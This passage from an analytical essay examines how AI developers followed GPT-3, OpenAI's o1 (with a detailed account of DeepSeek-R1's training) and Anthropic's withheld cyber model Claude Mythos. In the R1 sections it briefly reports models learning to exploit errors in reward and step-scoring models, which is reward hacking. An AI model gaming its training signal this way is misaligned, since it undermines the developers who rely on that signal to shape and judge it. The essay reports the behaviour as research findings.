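In AI training, the value of knowing that an approach works therefore depends on what the follower already has. A company with experienced staff and tens of thousands of suitable chips resembles Heisenberg in August 1945, and that knowledge may be most of what it lacks. A company with neither is closer to the Chinese engine makers and would learn from the same news only that it is behind. When one AI developer matches another within months, we should ask what staff and chips it already had before crediting its speed to the other's demonstration.

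## GPT-3 and the laboratories that followed it

In May 2020 the American company OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task after reading a few examples of it. OpenAI built GPT-3 much like the earlier GPT-2 but made it more than a hundred times larger, so the model showed that scale alone could produce abilities that smaller models mostly lacked.

Other developers then set out to match GPT-3, with very different numbers of engineers and chips. The researcher Ben Cottier has tried to estimate how much each kind of knowledge helped them.

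### What OpenAI gave away

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described their approach as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The team also trained seven smaller versions and showed how performance rose with size. For each version, they listed settings such as the learning rate, which governs how much each training step changes the model.

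OpenAI kept GPT-3's trained parameters and training code to itself and let outsiders use the model only through an online service. But rivals learned from the paper announcing GPT-3 that the model worked, roughly why it worked, and much of how it was built. Soviet physicists had to wait for the equivalent information about the atomic bomb until the Smyth Report came out, a few days after Hiroshima.

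OpenAI had already pointed in this direction in January 2020, when it published its "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as developers add parameters, data and compute. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) write in *Scaling Language Models* that GPT-3 achieved the gains that such research had predicted. GPT-3 also showed that useful abilities came with the smaller errors, which nobody could be sure of from the scaling laws alone.

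### Seven months or nineteen

Cottier did most of the research for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* in 2022. He made case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and compiled a database of their dates, costs and teams. He also consulted about thirty experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models.

Cottier counted seven months from GPT-3's publication to when DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, finished training Gopher, a better model. He counted 23 months to when Meta published OPT-175B, an explicit replication of GPT-3 that it shared with researchers who applied for it. The table compares Gopher and OPT-175B on the same end points, using Cottier's guess that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. All the figures are approximate.

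| Follower | From GPT-3's paper to the follower's trained model | From paper to paper | From trained model to trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 months | 19 months | 14 months |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 19 months | 23 months | 26 months |

The two followers' papers appeared only about four months apart, because DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year. The first comparable model the public heard of was HyperCLOVA, which the South Korean company Naver announced a year after GPT-3's paper.

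Meta's 23 months are also a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. Roughly sixteen of those months passed before the project began. The team then produced the trained model in only about eleven weeks and took another four months to publish. Like France with the hydrogen bomb, Meta was not trying to build an equivalent for most of the time it appeared to be behind, though it did train smaller language models during that period.

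OPT-175B only just counts as a match for GPT-3. Its average accuracy was about 2 per cent lower, the most that Cottier allowed for an equally good model, and he admits that this limit was somewhat arbitrary. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three when neither model was given examples in the prompt. It lagged a little further behind when both were given examples, and learning from such examples was the ability that had made GPT-3 remarkable.

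### Cottier's estimates

Cottier gave each estimate a 90% interval, meaning a range that he thought had a nine-in-ten chance of containing the true value.

| Quantity | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How much earlier GPT-3 came than experts would have expected | 11 months | 5 to 17 months |
| How much knowing of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| Share of the compute cost of replicating GPT-3 that its published settings saved | 8% | 1% to 20% |
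| How much published training code would have sped up EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| How much published training code would have sped up Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| How much the lack of a public dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

EleutherAI was an independent collective that wanted to replicate GPT-3 and give the result away. Its contributors mostly worked on the project part-time, which partly explains why code would have saved it more calendar time than it saved Meta.

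The figures of six months for the demonstration and two weeks or two months for the code describe different followers, so they support the strongest part of Wiener's claim less than they appear to. Cottier did not estimate how much the demonstration helped EleutherAI, whose project to copy GPT-3 could hardly have existed without it. He thought DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, and lacked only the insight that such models were useful and that scaling them up brought predictable gains.

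That insight combines feasibility knowledge (a model like GPT-3 is possible) with direction knowledge (scale is the way to build one), so we can't tell how much of the six months saved came from each.

The settings seem to have been worth little partly because so much else was public. Cottier first estimated that finding good settings takes about 16 per cent of the total compute cost, then halved the figure because a follower without OpenAI's list could have started from the settings of a similar model. According to Rethink Priorities, every developer in his case studies had published such details. The chip maker Nvidia had also released Megatron-LM, free software for training large models, in 2019, and both Meta and EleutherAI used it. So Cottier was estimating the value of one more disclosure in a field where most methods were already public. A follower without those methods would have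 valued them far more.

### Where the six months came from

To estimate the speed-up, Cottier first asked when experts would have expected a model trained with as much compute as GPT-3. He used three methods:

- The average trend in compute for earlier language and other AI models pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3's paper.
- Some earlier models had used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted. Allowing for that, he got July 2020, only two months after the paper.
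- A researcher who had trained large models told him that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early.

He weighted these answers at 30, 50 and 20 per cent, which gives an average of 11 months. The second method alone, which he trusted most, gave two months.

Cottier used the 11 months as his starting point for DeepMind and Google, then used his judgement to lower it to six. One reason was that Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. He also widened the interval around his estimate because he knew almost nothing about what either company had been planning. Others were more surprised by GPT-3 than Turc was. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report of a discussion about the model, records that participants found it remarkable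 that such abilities emerged merely from scaling.

He also estimates that it would have taken anyone else the same six months to reach GPT-3's capabilities, or to find the scaling laws, if OpenAI had published neither paper. This reuses his first estimate, so it does not provide independent support.

Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher and the last-named author of the Gopher paper, gave the most direct testimony. He told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind was therefore already pursuing scale, and the news apparently made it more willing to commit. In the earlier model, p may have risen because managers became more confident that scale would work, or V may have risen because they did not want to fall behind a competitor.

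Irving did not make clear whether the push came from the paper, the later publicity or what people in the industry already knew. Cottier could not separate these influences. At least two developers at leading laboratories agreed with him that news of unpublished work sometimes passes between companies, so DeepMind may have known something about GPT-3 before the public did. If it did, keeping the paper secret would have gained OpenAI less time than the six months suggests.

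### Chips first, then engineers

Cottier ranked access to compute as the largest barrier to building a model like GPT-3, followed by machine-learning and engineering skill. EleutherAI and Meta both followed GPT-3's published design closely but had very different amounts of compute. EleutherAI trained on 96 Nvidia chips, which a cloud company provided free, while Meta used 992 chips of the same type with more memory. EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

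Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) write in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they lacked the resources to search for good settings for a model with 20 billion parameters, so they used OpenAI's as a guide. OpenAI had not trained a model of that size, so they calculated a learning rate from the ones it had used for models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Cottier estimated in one part of his study that OpenAI's settings saved them two weeks, and in another part a month. Either figure may understate the benefit, since a group without the resources to search may otherwise have to guess.

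The group also discovered an error in its code when training had gone too far for it to restart, although a richer developer could have done so. Small tests later suggested that the error was harmless.

Sid Black, one of the project's leaders, thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the group had enough talent to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier suspected that Black was overconfident, because the group had never had the chance to run into the problems that appear at full scale.

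Meta did run into them. Zhang and colleagues took most of their settings from OpenAI's paper, but hardware failures still forced them to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Training also became unstable several times, and the team found that it could usually recover by returning to an earlier saved version and lowering the learning rate. The team also tried a different training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and it switched back. None of this was in the recipe, and experienced people had to work it out during an expensive run. Meta then published its logbook, which turned some of that experience into method knowledge for later teams.

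Waiting also made it cheaper to replicate GPT-3. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million in compute for GPT-3 and about $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Public methods and software made replication easier, but Meta also had newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient, and it would have had them even if OpenAI had published nothing.

### The paper that few people noticed

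Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest help to followers, ahead of donated compute and free software. Little of that publicity came directly from the paper. OpenAI had written it to avoid hype and did not publish the blog post that usually accompanied its important results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at one or two per cent of their later peak for the first six weeks after the paper came out.

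In July, people with early access to the online service began posting examples on Twitter. The most popular showed GPT-3 writing software that worked. Searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July, about two months after the paper. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) even says that OpenAI unveiled GPT-3 in July.

The paper was already a credible announcement, so by the definition used here the demonstration took place in May. But most people became interested only when they could watch the model do something they understood. A company can therefore delay much of the reaction to a result by publishing it in a dull form, at least until its customers start showing the product to each other.

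Search figures measure public interest, though, and DeepMind's researchers did not need Twitter to learn about an important paper in their field. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, so either the paper or the July publicity could have influenced the decision to train it. The publicity may have mattered more to executives and investors, who had to pay for such projects and were less likely to read a long technical paper.

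### What developers publish now

OpenAI and DeepMind had delayed their papers, partly to postpone wide access to powerful models. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier, and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. He thought both delays had probably slowed other developers significantly, but did not estimate by how much.

Cottier was also 70 per cent confident that the leading developers would publish less in future, and they have. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported the model's test results but not its size, training data or training method. Some developers of open-weight models still explain their methods in detail, as Meta did for Llama 3 in 2024. Cottier's low estimates for settings and code come from a period when nearly everyone published these details, so the estimates probably understate what a follower would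 gain today from learning a leading company's secret method.

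## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model far better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors, but kept the training method secret. A little over four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, and published its training method. We can therefore compare developers who tried to match o1 knowing only its results with those who also had DeepSeek's method. GPT-3 doesn't allow this comparison, because OpenAI's paper reported the results and the method together.

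o1 was the first *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Earlier models could show their steps if a user asked, but they rarely noticed a mistake and went back. A reasoning model may write thousands of words on one problem, check a result, abandon an approach and try another. Writing more takes more computing, so a developer can spend compute on better answers after training as well as during it.

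### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 did better than the experts with PhDs OpenAI recruited for comparison.

OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. One chart showed accuracy on the AIME rising steadily with more of this training, and another showed it rising with the time the model spent thinking about each problem. OpenAI also published the reasoning of an early version, o1-preview, on several problems.

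Users of o1-preview saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the raw reasoning. It wanted to monitor the text for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving it unpolished and therefore unsuitable for users. It also mentioned competitive advantage, presumably because a rival could have trained its own model on the text.

| What OpenAI published or withheld | Kind of knowledge |
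|---|---|
| Test scores and public access to o1-preview | Feasibility |
| The statement that reinforcement learning produced the reasoning | Direction |
| The two charts | Direction, and the feasibility of going further |
| Examples of reasoning on several problems | Direction, with a little method |
| The algorithm, the training problems and the way of scoring attempts (withheld) | Method |
| Raw reasoning on users' own problems (withheld) | Method, as possible training data |

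The charts were probably the most useful part for a rival. A team that tried reinforcement learning and got a small improvement could now expect a larger one from more training. OpenAI had therefore revealed more than the fact that such a model was possible, so this case doesn't show what effect that fact would have had alone.

### The first followers

Five models from four companies followed within 130 days.

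| Date | Model | Days after o1's announcement | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | A chatbot that showed its reasoning |
| 27 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 76 | The trained model, without a research paper |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 | Experimental access, with visible reasoning |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | The trained model and a detailed paper |
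| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | 130 | A detailed paper, without the trained model |

DeepSeek (2024) presented its preview as equal to o1-preview on two mathematics tests, and published its own chart of scores rising with the length of the reasoning. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the preview solved 52.5 per cent of the AIME problems against o1-preview's 44.6, but did worse on graduate-level science and real-world coding. Its AIME score was also well below the 74 per cent that OpenAI had announced for the full o1. But The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* pointed out that users could watch it reason. Ten weeks after o1-preview's release, anyone could therefore read the sort of text that OpenAI was hiding, though from a different model.

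Willison's *QwQ* (2024) described Alibaba's model as "clearly inspired" by o1. ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024) noted that the model came without a paper, so other developers learned little about how Alibaba had made it.

R1 was a much closer match. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, compared it with OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME and o1 scored 79.2. R1 scored lower on GPQA Diamond, with 71.5 per cent against 75.7, and was much worse at recalling simple facts. They later tried the 2025 AIME, which R1 could not have seen in training because nobody had published the questions yet. R1 solved 75 per cent and o1 solved 80 per cent, so memorised answers can't explain most of R1's success.

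The lag depends on where we start counting. It was 130 days from OpenAI's announcement to R1, but 46 from the release of the full o1, which *Test-time compute* dates to 5 December. If we count from when OpenAI first had such a model working internally, the lag was longer than 130 days by an unknown amount. A commenter in *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* complained that people discuss older AI announcements as though they had happened last month, which makes followers look faster than they are.

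### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large language model it had trained to predict text, mostly from web pages and e-books. From this model it first made an experimental one, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, without examples of good reasoning, on problems whose answers a computer could check, such as calculations with one correct result and programming tasks with a set of tests.

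For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong (with a separate reward for laying the answer out properly). Guo and colleagues then compared each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The method therefore needs a starting model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

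DeepSeek calls this technique group relative policy optimization. The standard alternative trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out, which is hard when the first model may reverse its reasoning halfway through. Using the group average makes the second model unnecessary, which saves memory and computing. In one of DeepSeek's tests, the older technique did nearly as well after careful tuning, so the new technique's main advantage was efficiency.

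Each training step used 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 512 attempts. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers became longer. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training but frequent after step 8,000. The rewards depended only on the answer and its format, so the model learned to check its work because attempts that included checking were more often correct.

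R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek made the final R1 in four further stages, starting again from the base model:

1. It collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another DeepSeek model rewrite them in a readable style, and trained the base model to imitate them.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
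3. It used the result to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on all of them.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Models trained to predict human preferences supplied some of these rewards, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit their errors if training continued for longer.

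The first of these stages reduced accuracy on the AIME to 59 per cent, and the later ones raised it to 79.8 per cent. R1 was therefore only slightly better than R1-Zero at this exam, and most of its mathematical ability came from the simplest part of the training. It was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and at general conversation.

### The approaches DeepSeek dropped

Guo and colleagues also described two failed approaches. One was to reward each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. They found it hard to define a step or to decide whether one was correct, and the main model could exploit flaws in a model that scored the steps.

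The other was Monte Carlo tree search, a method DeepMind had used in its Go program AlphaGo to explore many possible continuations. There are vastly more ways to continue a paragraph than a game of Go. When DeepSeek limited the search to make it manageable, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a second model to judge unfinished reasoning, and DeepSeek could not train one well enough for the process to keep improving.

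Some outsiders had expected o1 to depend on methods like these. *OpenAI o1*, an online primer, suggested that o1's reasoning could supply training data for later versions, much as tree search had for AlphaGo. The investment firm Sequoia Capital introduced its podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* by describing o1 as a merger of language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning". OpenAI's post may have encouraged such guesses by mentioning a learned scoring function that chose the best of 1,000 answers and raised o1's AIME score to 93 per cent. *o1 a technical primer* made a better guess, arguing that o1 used reinforcement learning without any explicit search, which is also how DeepSeek trained R1.

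OpenAI has not published o1's method, so DeepSeek's failures do not show that OpenAI avoided these approaches. Guo and colleagues say that others might still get them to work. But a team reading their paper in January 2025 could set both approaches aside and start with the simple recipe. The Smyth Report had offered its readers the same kind of saving in work. Moonshot's researchers had independently reached a similar conclusion. Their paper on Kimi k1.5 reports good results from reinforcement learning without tree search or rewards for individual steps.

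### From published recipe to small reproductions

On 24 January, four days after R1's release, the Berkeley doctoral student Jiayi Pan announced TinyZero, one of the first reproductions of R1's method. His group had used R1-Zero's approach to train a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model began to check and revise its attempts, and Pan put the cost at less than $30.

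The next day a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems. It solved roughly a third of the 2024 AIME problems. R1 had come out only five days earlier, so the group had probably already been working on something similar. On 28 January Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced a third project, Open-R1, to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released.

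None of these matched R1, which had 671 billion parameters and solved four-fifths of the AIME problems. TinyZero reproduced the most surprising effect, that a model learns to check itself when training rewards only correct answers, but only in one narrow game. The Hong Kong group started from a model that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics. Guo and colleagues had tried two small models of their own, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but the models' reasoning got longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate on the AIME.

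Comparing 130 days without a recipe to four days with one would therefore be misleading. The 130 days ended with a model about as good as o1, while the four days ended with a small demonstration of the same effect. A fairer comparison is with Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Alibaba released it on 5 March 2025, 44 days after R1, and claimed that reinforcement learning had made it perform comparably to R1 (Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). Those 44 days are about a third of the time DeepSeek had needed to match o1. But Alibaba had been training reasoning models since at least November, so it may have needed little from DeepSeek's paper.

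Many followers did not need to repeat the training. DeepSeek had used R1's 800,000 training examples to teach smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta to reason, without reinforcement learning. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone solved 47 per cent. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reported that R1's licence also allowed anyone to train new models on its outputs.

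Clark, in *Import AI 397*, thought this mattered more than R1's scores. He argued that controlling such systems would require restricting access to samples of their reasoning as well as to chips and electricity, because fewer than a million samples were enough to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. OpenAI had tried to protect its samples, but once R1 was available for download, anyone could generate their own. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with both companies and favours restrictions on chip exports to China, but DeepSeek's published results support his technical point.

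### What DeepSeek already had

The basic ideas were public long before o1. Since 2022, researchers had been prompting models to reason in steps and training them on the models' own successful solutions. DeepSeek's researchers had published their group-scoring technique in work on mathematical reasoning in early 2024, at least half a year before OpenAI announced o1. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry. DeepSeek therefore had earlier work to build on, and o1 was not a complete surprise.

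DeepSeek may have found the main result before OpenAI announced it. In the revised version of their paper, Guo and colleagues describe an experiment on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. They write that they ran the experiment "prior to the launch" of o1 to ensure the starting model had not been trained on any reasoning text.

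If they ran the experiment in the few weeks between the two releases, they learned much less from o1 about what was possible. But the sentence may only mean that Alibaba released the starting model before o1 came out. This reading fits the stated purpose better, because a team working in August 2024 would have had no reason to guard against text from a reasoning model that did not yet exist.

o1 is more likely to have helped DeepSeek when its experiments with small models failed. Guo and colleagues do not say when that happened. If it was after September, the team knew that another company had succeeded with the same general approach, so it had good reason to blame the size of its models and try larger ones. A team without that knowledge might have concluded that reinforcement learning produced only long, repetitive text. In the earlier model of a rival's decision, o1 would have kept DeepSeek's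 p from falling.

DeepSeek's strong base model mattered at least as much. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million and the cost of turning it into R1 at $294,000. The $294,000 assumes each chip rents for $2 an hour and leaves out earlier experiments on smaller models. The two main runs took about 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, less than twelve days in total. DeepSeek did not release V3, which is built on the same base model, until December 2024, so it could hardly have finished R1 much earlier, whatever it knew about o1. It probably spent part of the 130 days waiting for the base model.

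Staff movement seems to explain little in this case. No public evidence shows that anyone who had worked on o1 joined DeepSeek. In a 2025 study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China. Researchers can still hear about a rival's methods from friends or at conferences, and such conversations leave no record.

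### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's model?

DeepSeek may also have distilled OpenAI's models, meaning that it trained its own on their outputs. This help would differ from the four kinds of knowledge, because a company that distils a rival's model gets some of that model's abilities without learning how the rival produced them.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish it. DeepSeek replied during the peer review of its paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the base model, like most others, had been trained on AI-generated text from the web. Guo and colleagues say that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's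 models, and that the base model may have indirectly gained knowledge from them.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as any in a publication could be. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who peer-reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure it was true, but that other labs' replications suggested the recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's data.

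There are further reasons to doubt that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning. OpenAI hid that reasoning, so DeepSeek could have collected only answers and summaries. The base model's knowledge cutoff was also July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so any OpenAI text in it came from older models that did not reason in this way. But DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples, and R1 also learned from writing and factual examples that DeepSeek had prepared for V3. OpenAI's outputs could have contributed to those examples, or to the base model, without being the source of R1's reasoning.

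Anthropic later similarly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of training on outputs from its model Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). That would be about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to teach smaller models to reason like R1. The accusation is more relevant to later Chinese models than to the original R1, because Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model when R1 came out.

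Epoch AI also mentions attempts to trace a model's training data from the words it uses unusually often. These suggest that DeepSeek trained on text from OpenAI's models and later from Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence, since people have similarly suggested that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Models also pick up each other's phrases from the web, so shared vocabulary does not prove deliberate copying.

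### The four-minute mile and the tenfold gap

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, also compares cases like R1 to the four-minute mile. Its two examples are reasoning models and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

A small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its first results. They knew some high-level features of its design, but not the exact architecture or training techniques. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the team published its own program, RoseTTAFold. On a standard measure of how closely a predicted protein shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computing.

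As with o1, the followers knew that the result was possible, knew something about which direction to take and knew almost nothing about the method, yet they reproduced most of the result. They were also already among the best groups in the field. The seven-month gap would be more informative if we knew how far they would have got by July 2021 without seeing DeepMind's results.

Epoch AI has heard a rumour, which it finds plausible, that Anthropic reproduced the idea of a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than five months after o1. If the rumour is true, a company can understand a rival's advance long before the public sees any sign that it has, and the gap between releases partly reflects when companies choose to launch products.

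But Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. Even a company that understood a new method instantly would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader continued to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to discover a great deal for themselves. American developers can also learn from Chinese work by reading DeepSeek's papers.

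R1 is partly an exception to this argument. Training caused little delay because DeepSeek already had a suitable base model, and the reinforcement learning took less than two weeks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch accepts that reasoning models might be one of the rare innovations large enough to offset such a gap in compute, but points out that OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, invented them. After an advance of this kind, a follower with little compute can match the leader once and still fall behind when the leader applies the same method on a larger scale.

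Distillation probably helps such followers more than imitation does. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by several times, but not tenfold. It works only while the follower has access to the stronger model's outputs, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies could keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.

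## Claude Mythos, announced but withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company decided against a general release largely because attackers could use the model's skills as well as defenders. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, more than 40 according to Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026), for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

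This makes Mythos a better test of Wiener's claim than GPT-3 or o1, because OpenAI revealed more about how it made those models. Anthropic kept Mythos's weights and training methods private, and described its training data only in general terms, as a mix of public and private material and text written by other models. A Chinese developer could collect Mythos's answers to train on only through someone with access.

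Anthropic did reveal a little direction knowledge. It presented Mythos as a general-purpose model that was also much better at programming and reasoning, so rivals could infer that they did not need to build a specialised hacking system. But on the whole Anthropic gave them strong evidence that such a model was possible and very little help in making one.

### Finding a flaw and completing an attack

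Several claims to have matched Mythos concern only part of what it could do. An attacker first has to find a flaw in software, and then needs an *exploit*, a working way to take advantage of it. An attack on a company usually takes many more steps to get from the first computer to control of the network. A model that is good at finding flaws can still be poor at all the later steps.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and combine those parts into a complete attack. This worried Anthropic more than the model's ability to find flaws, and was one of its main reasons for restricting the model.

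Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

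The evidence on exploits is much clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, into one index. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

### OpenAI's near match

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached similar results on some tests before the end of April. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

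GPT-5.5 fell slightly short of Mythos. Some early comparisons understated the gap because they used a weaker, pre-announcement version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI found that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at building exploits. Epoch put GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead of the trend.

Even so, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement made the same month. Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos since 24 February, so rumours may have reached OpenAI sooner, but six more weeks would hardly have been enough. OpenAI therefore made most of its progress towards matching Mythos without Anthropic's demonstration that it could be done.

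### China's answer, according to 360

The best-known Chinese response came on 24 June, 78 days after the announcement. The cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology presented two tools at a conference in Beijing, one for finding flaws and one for defence. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the flaw-finding tool "China's version of Mythos". According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (2026), the company said the tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Reuters could not verify either figure.

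Even if the figures are correct, they do not show that the tool matched Mythos. A count of flaws depends on how much software the company searched and how much it spent, and it does not cover exploits. Zhou also admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability. His company had combined existing models with databases of flaws, automated tools and its own expertise, which he said gave the tool "Mythos-equivalent capabilities".

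The speech is better evidence about motives. Zhou likened Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China needed its own as a deterrent. He complained that American organisations could use Mythos to scan Chinese systems, while Chinese companies were not allowed even to see it. In the earlier model of a rival's decision, the need for a deterrent raises V, the value of success. Zhou was also selling a product, which he could promote by describing a frightening American model that his customers could not buy.

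Chinese officials were worried too. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Such concern might bring developers more money or chips, but Chen's warning doesn't show that this had happened.

Some of Chinese companies' motivation to build their own version of Mythos may have come from being denied access to it, rather than from learning that it was possible. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone, these companies would still have learned that it was possible but would have had less need for their own.

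### What the two governments measured in July

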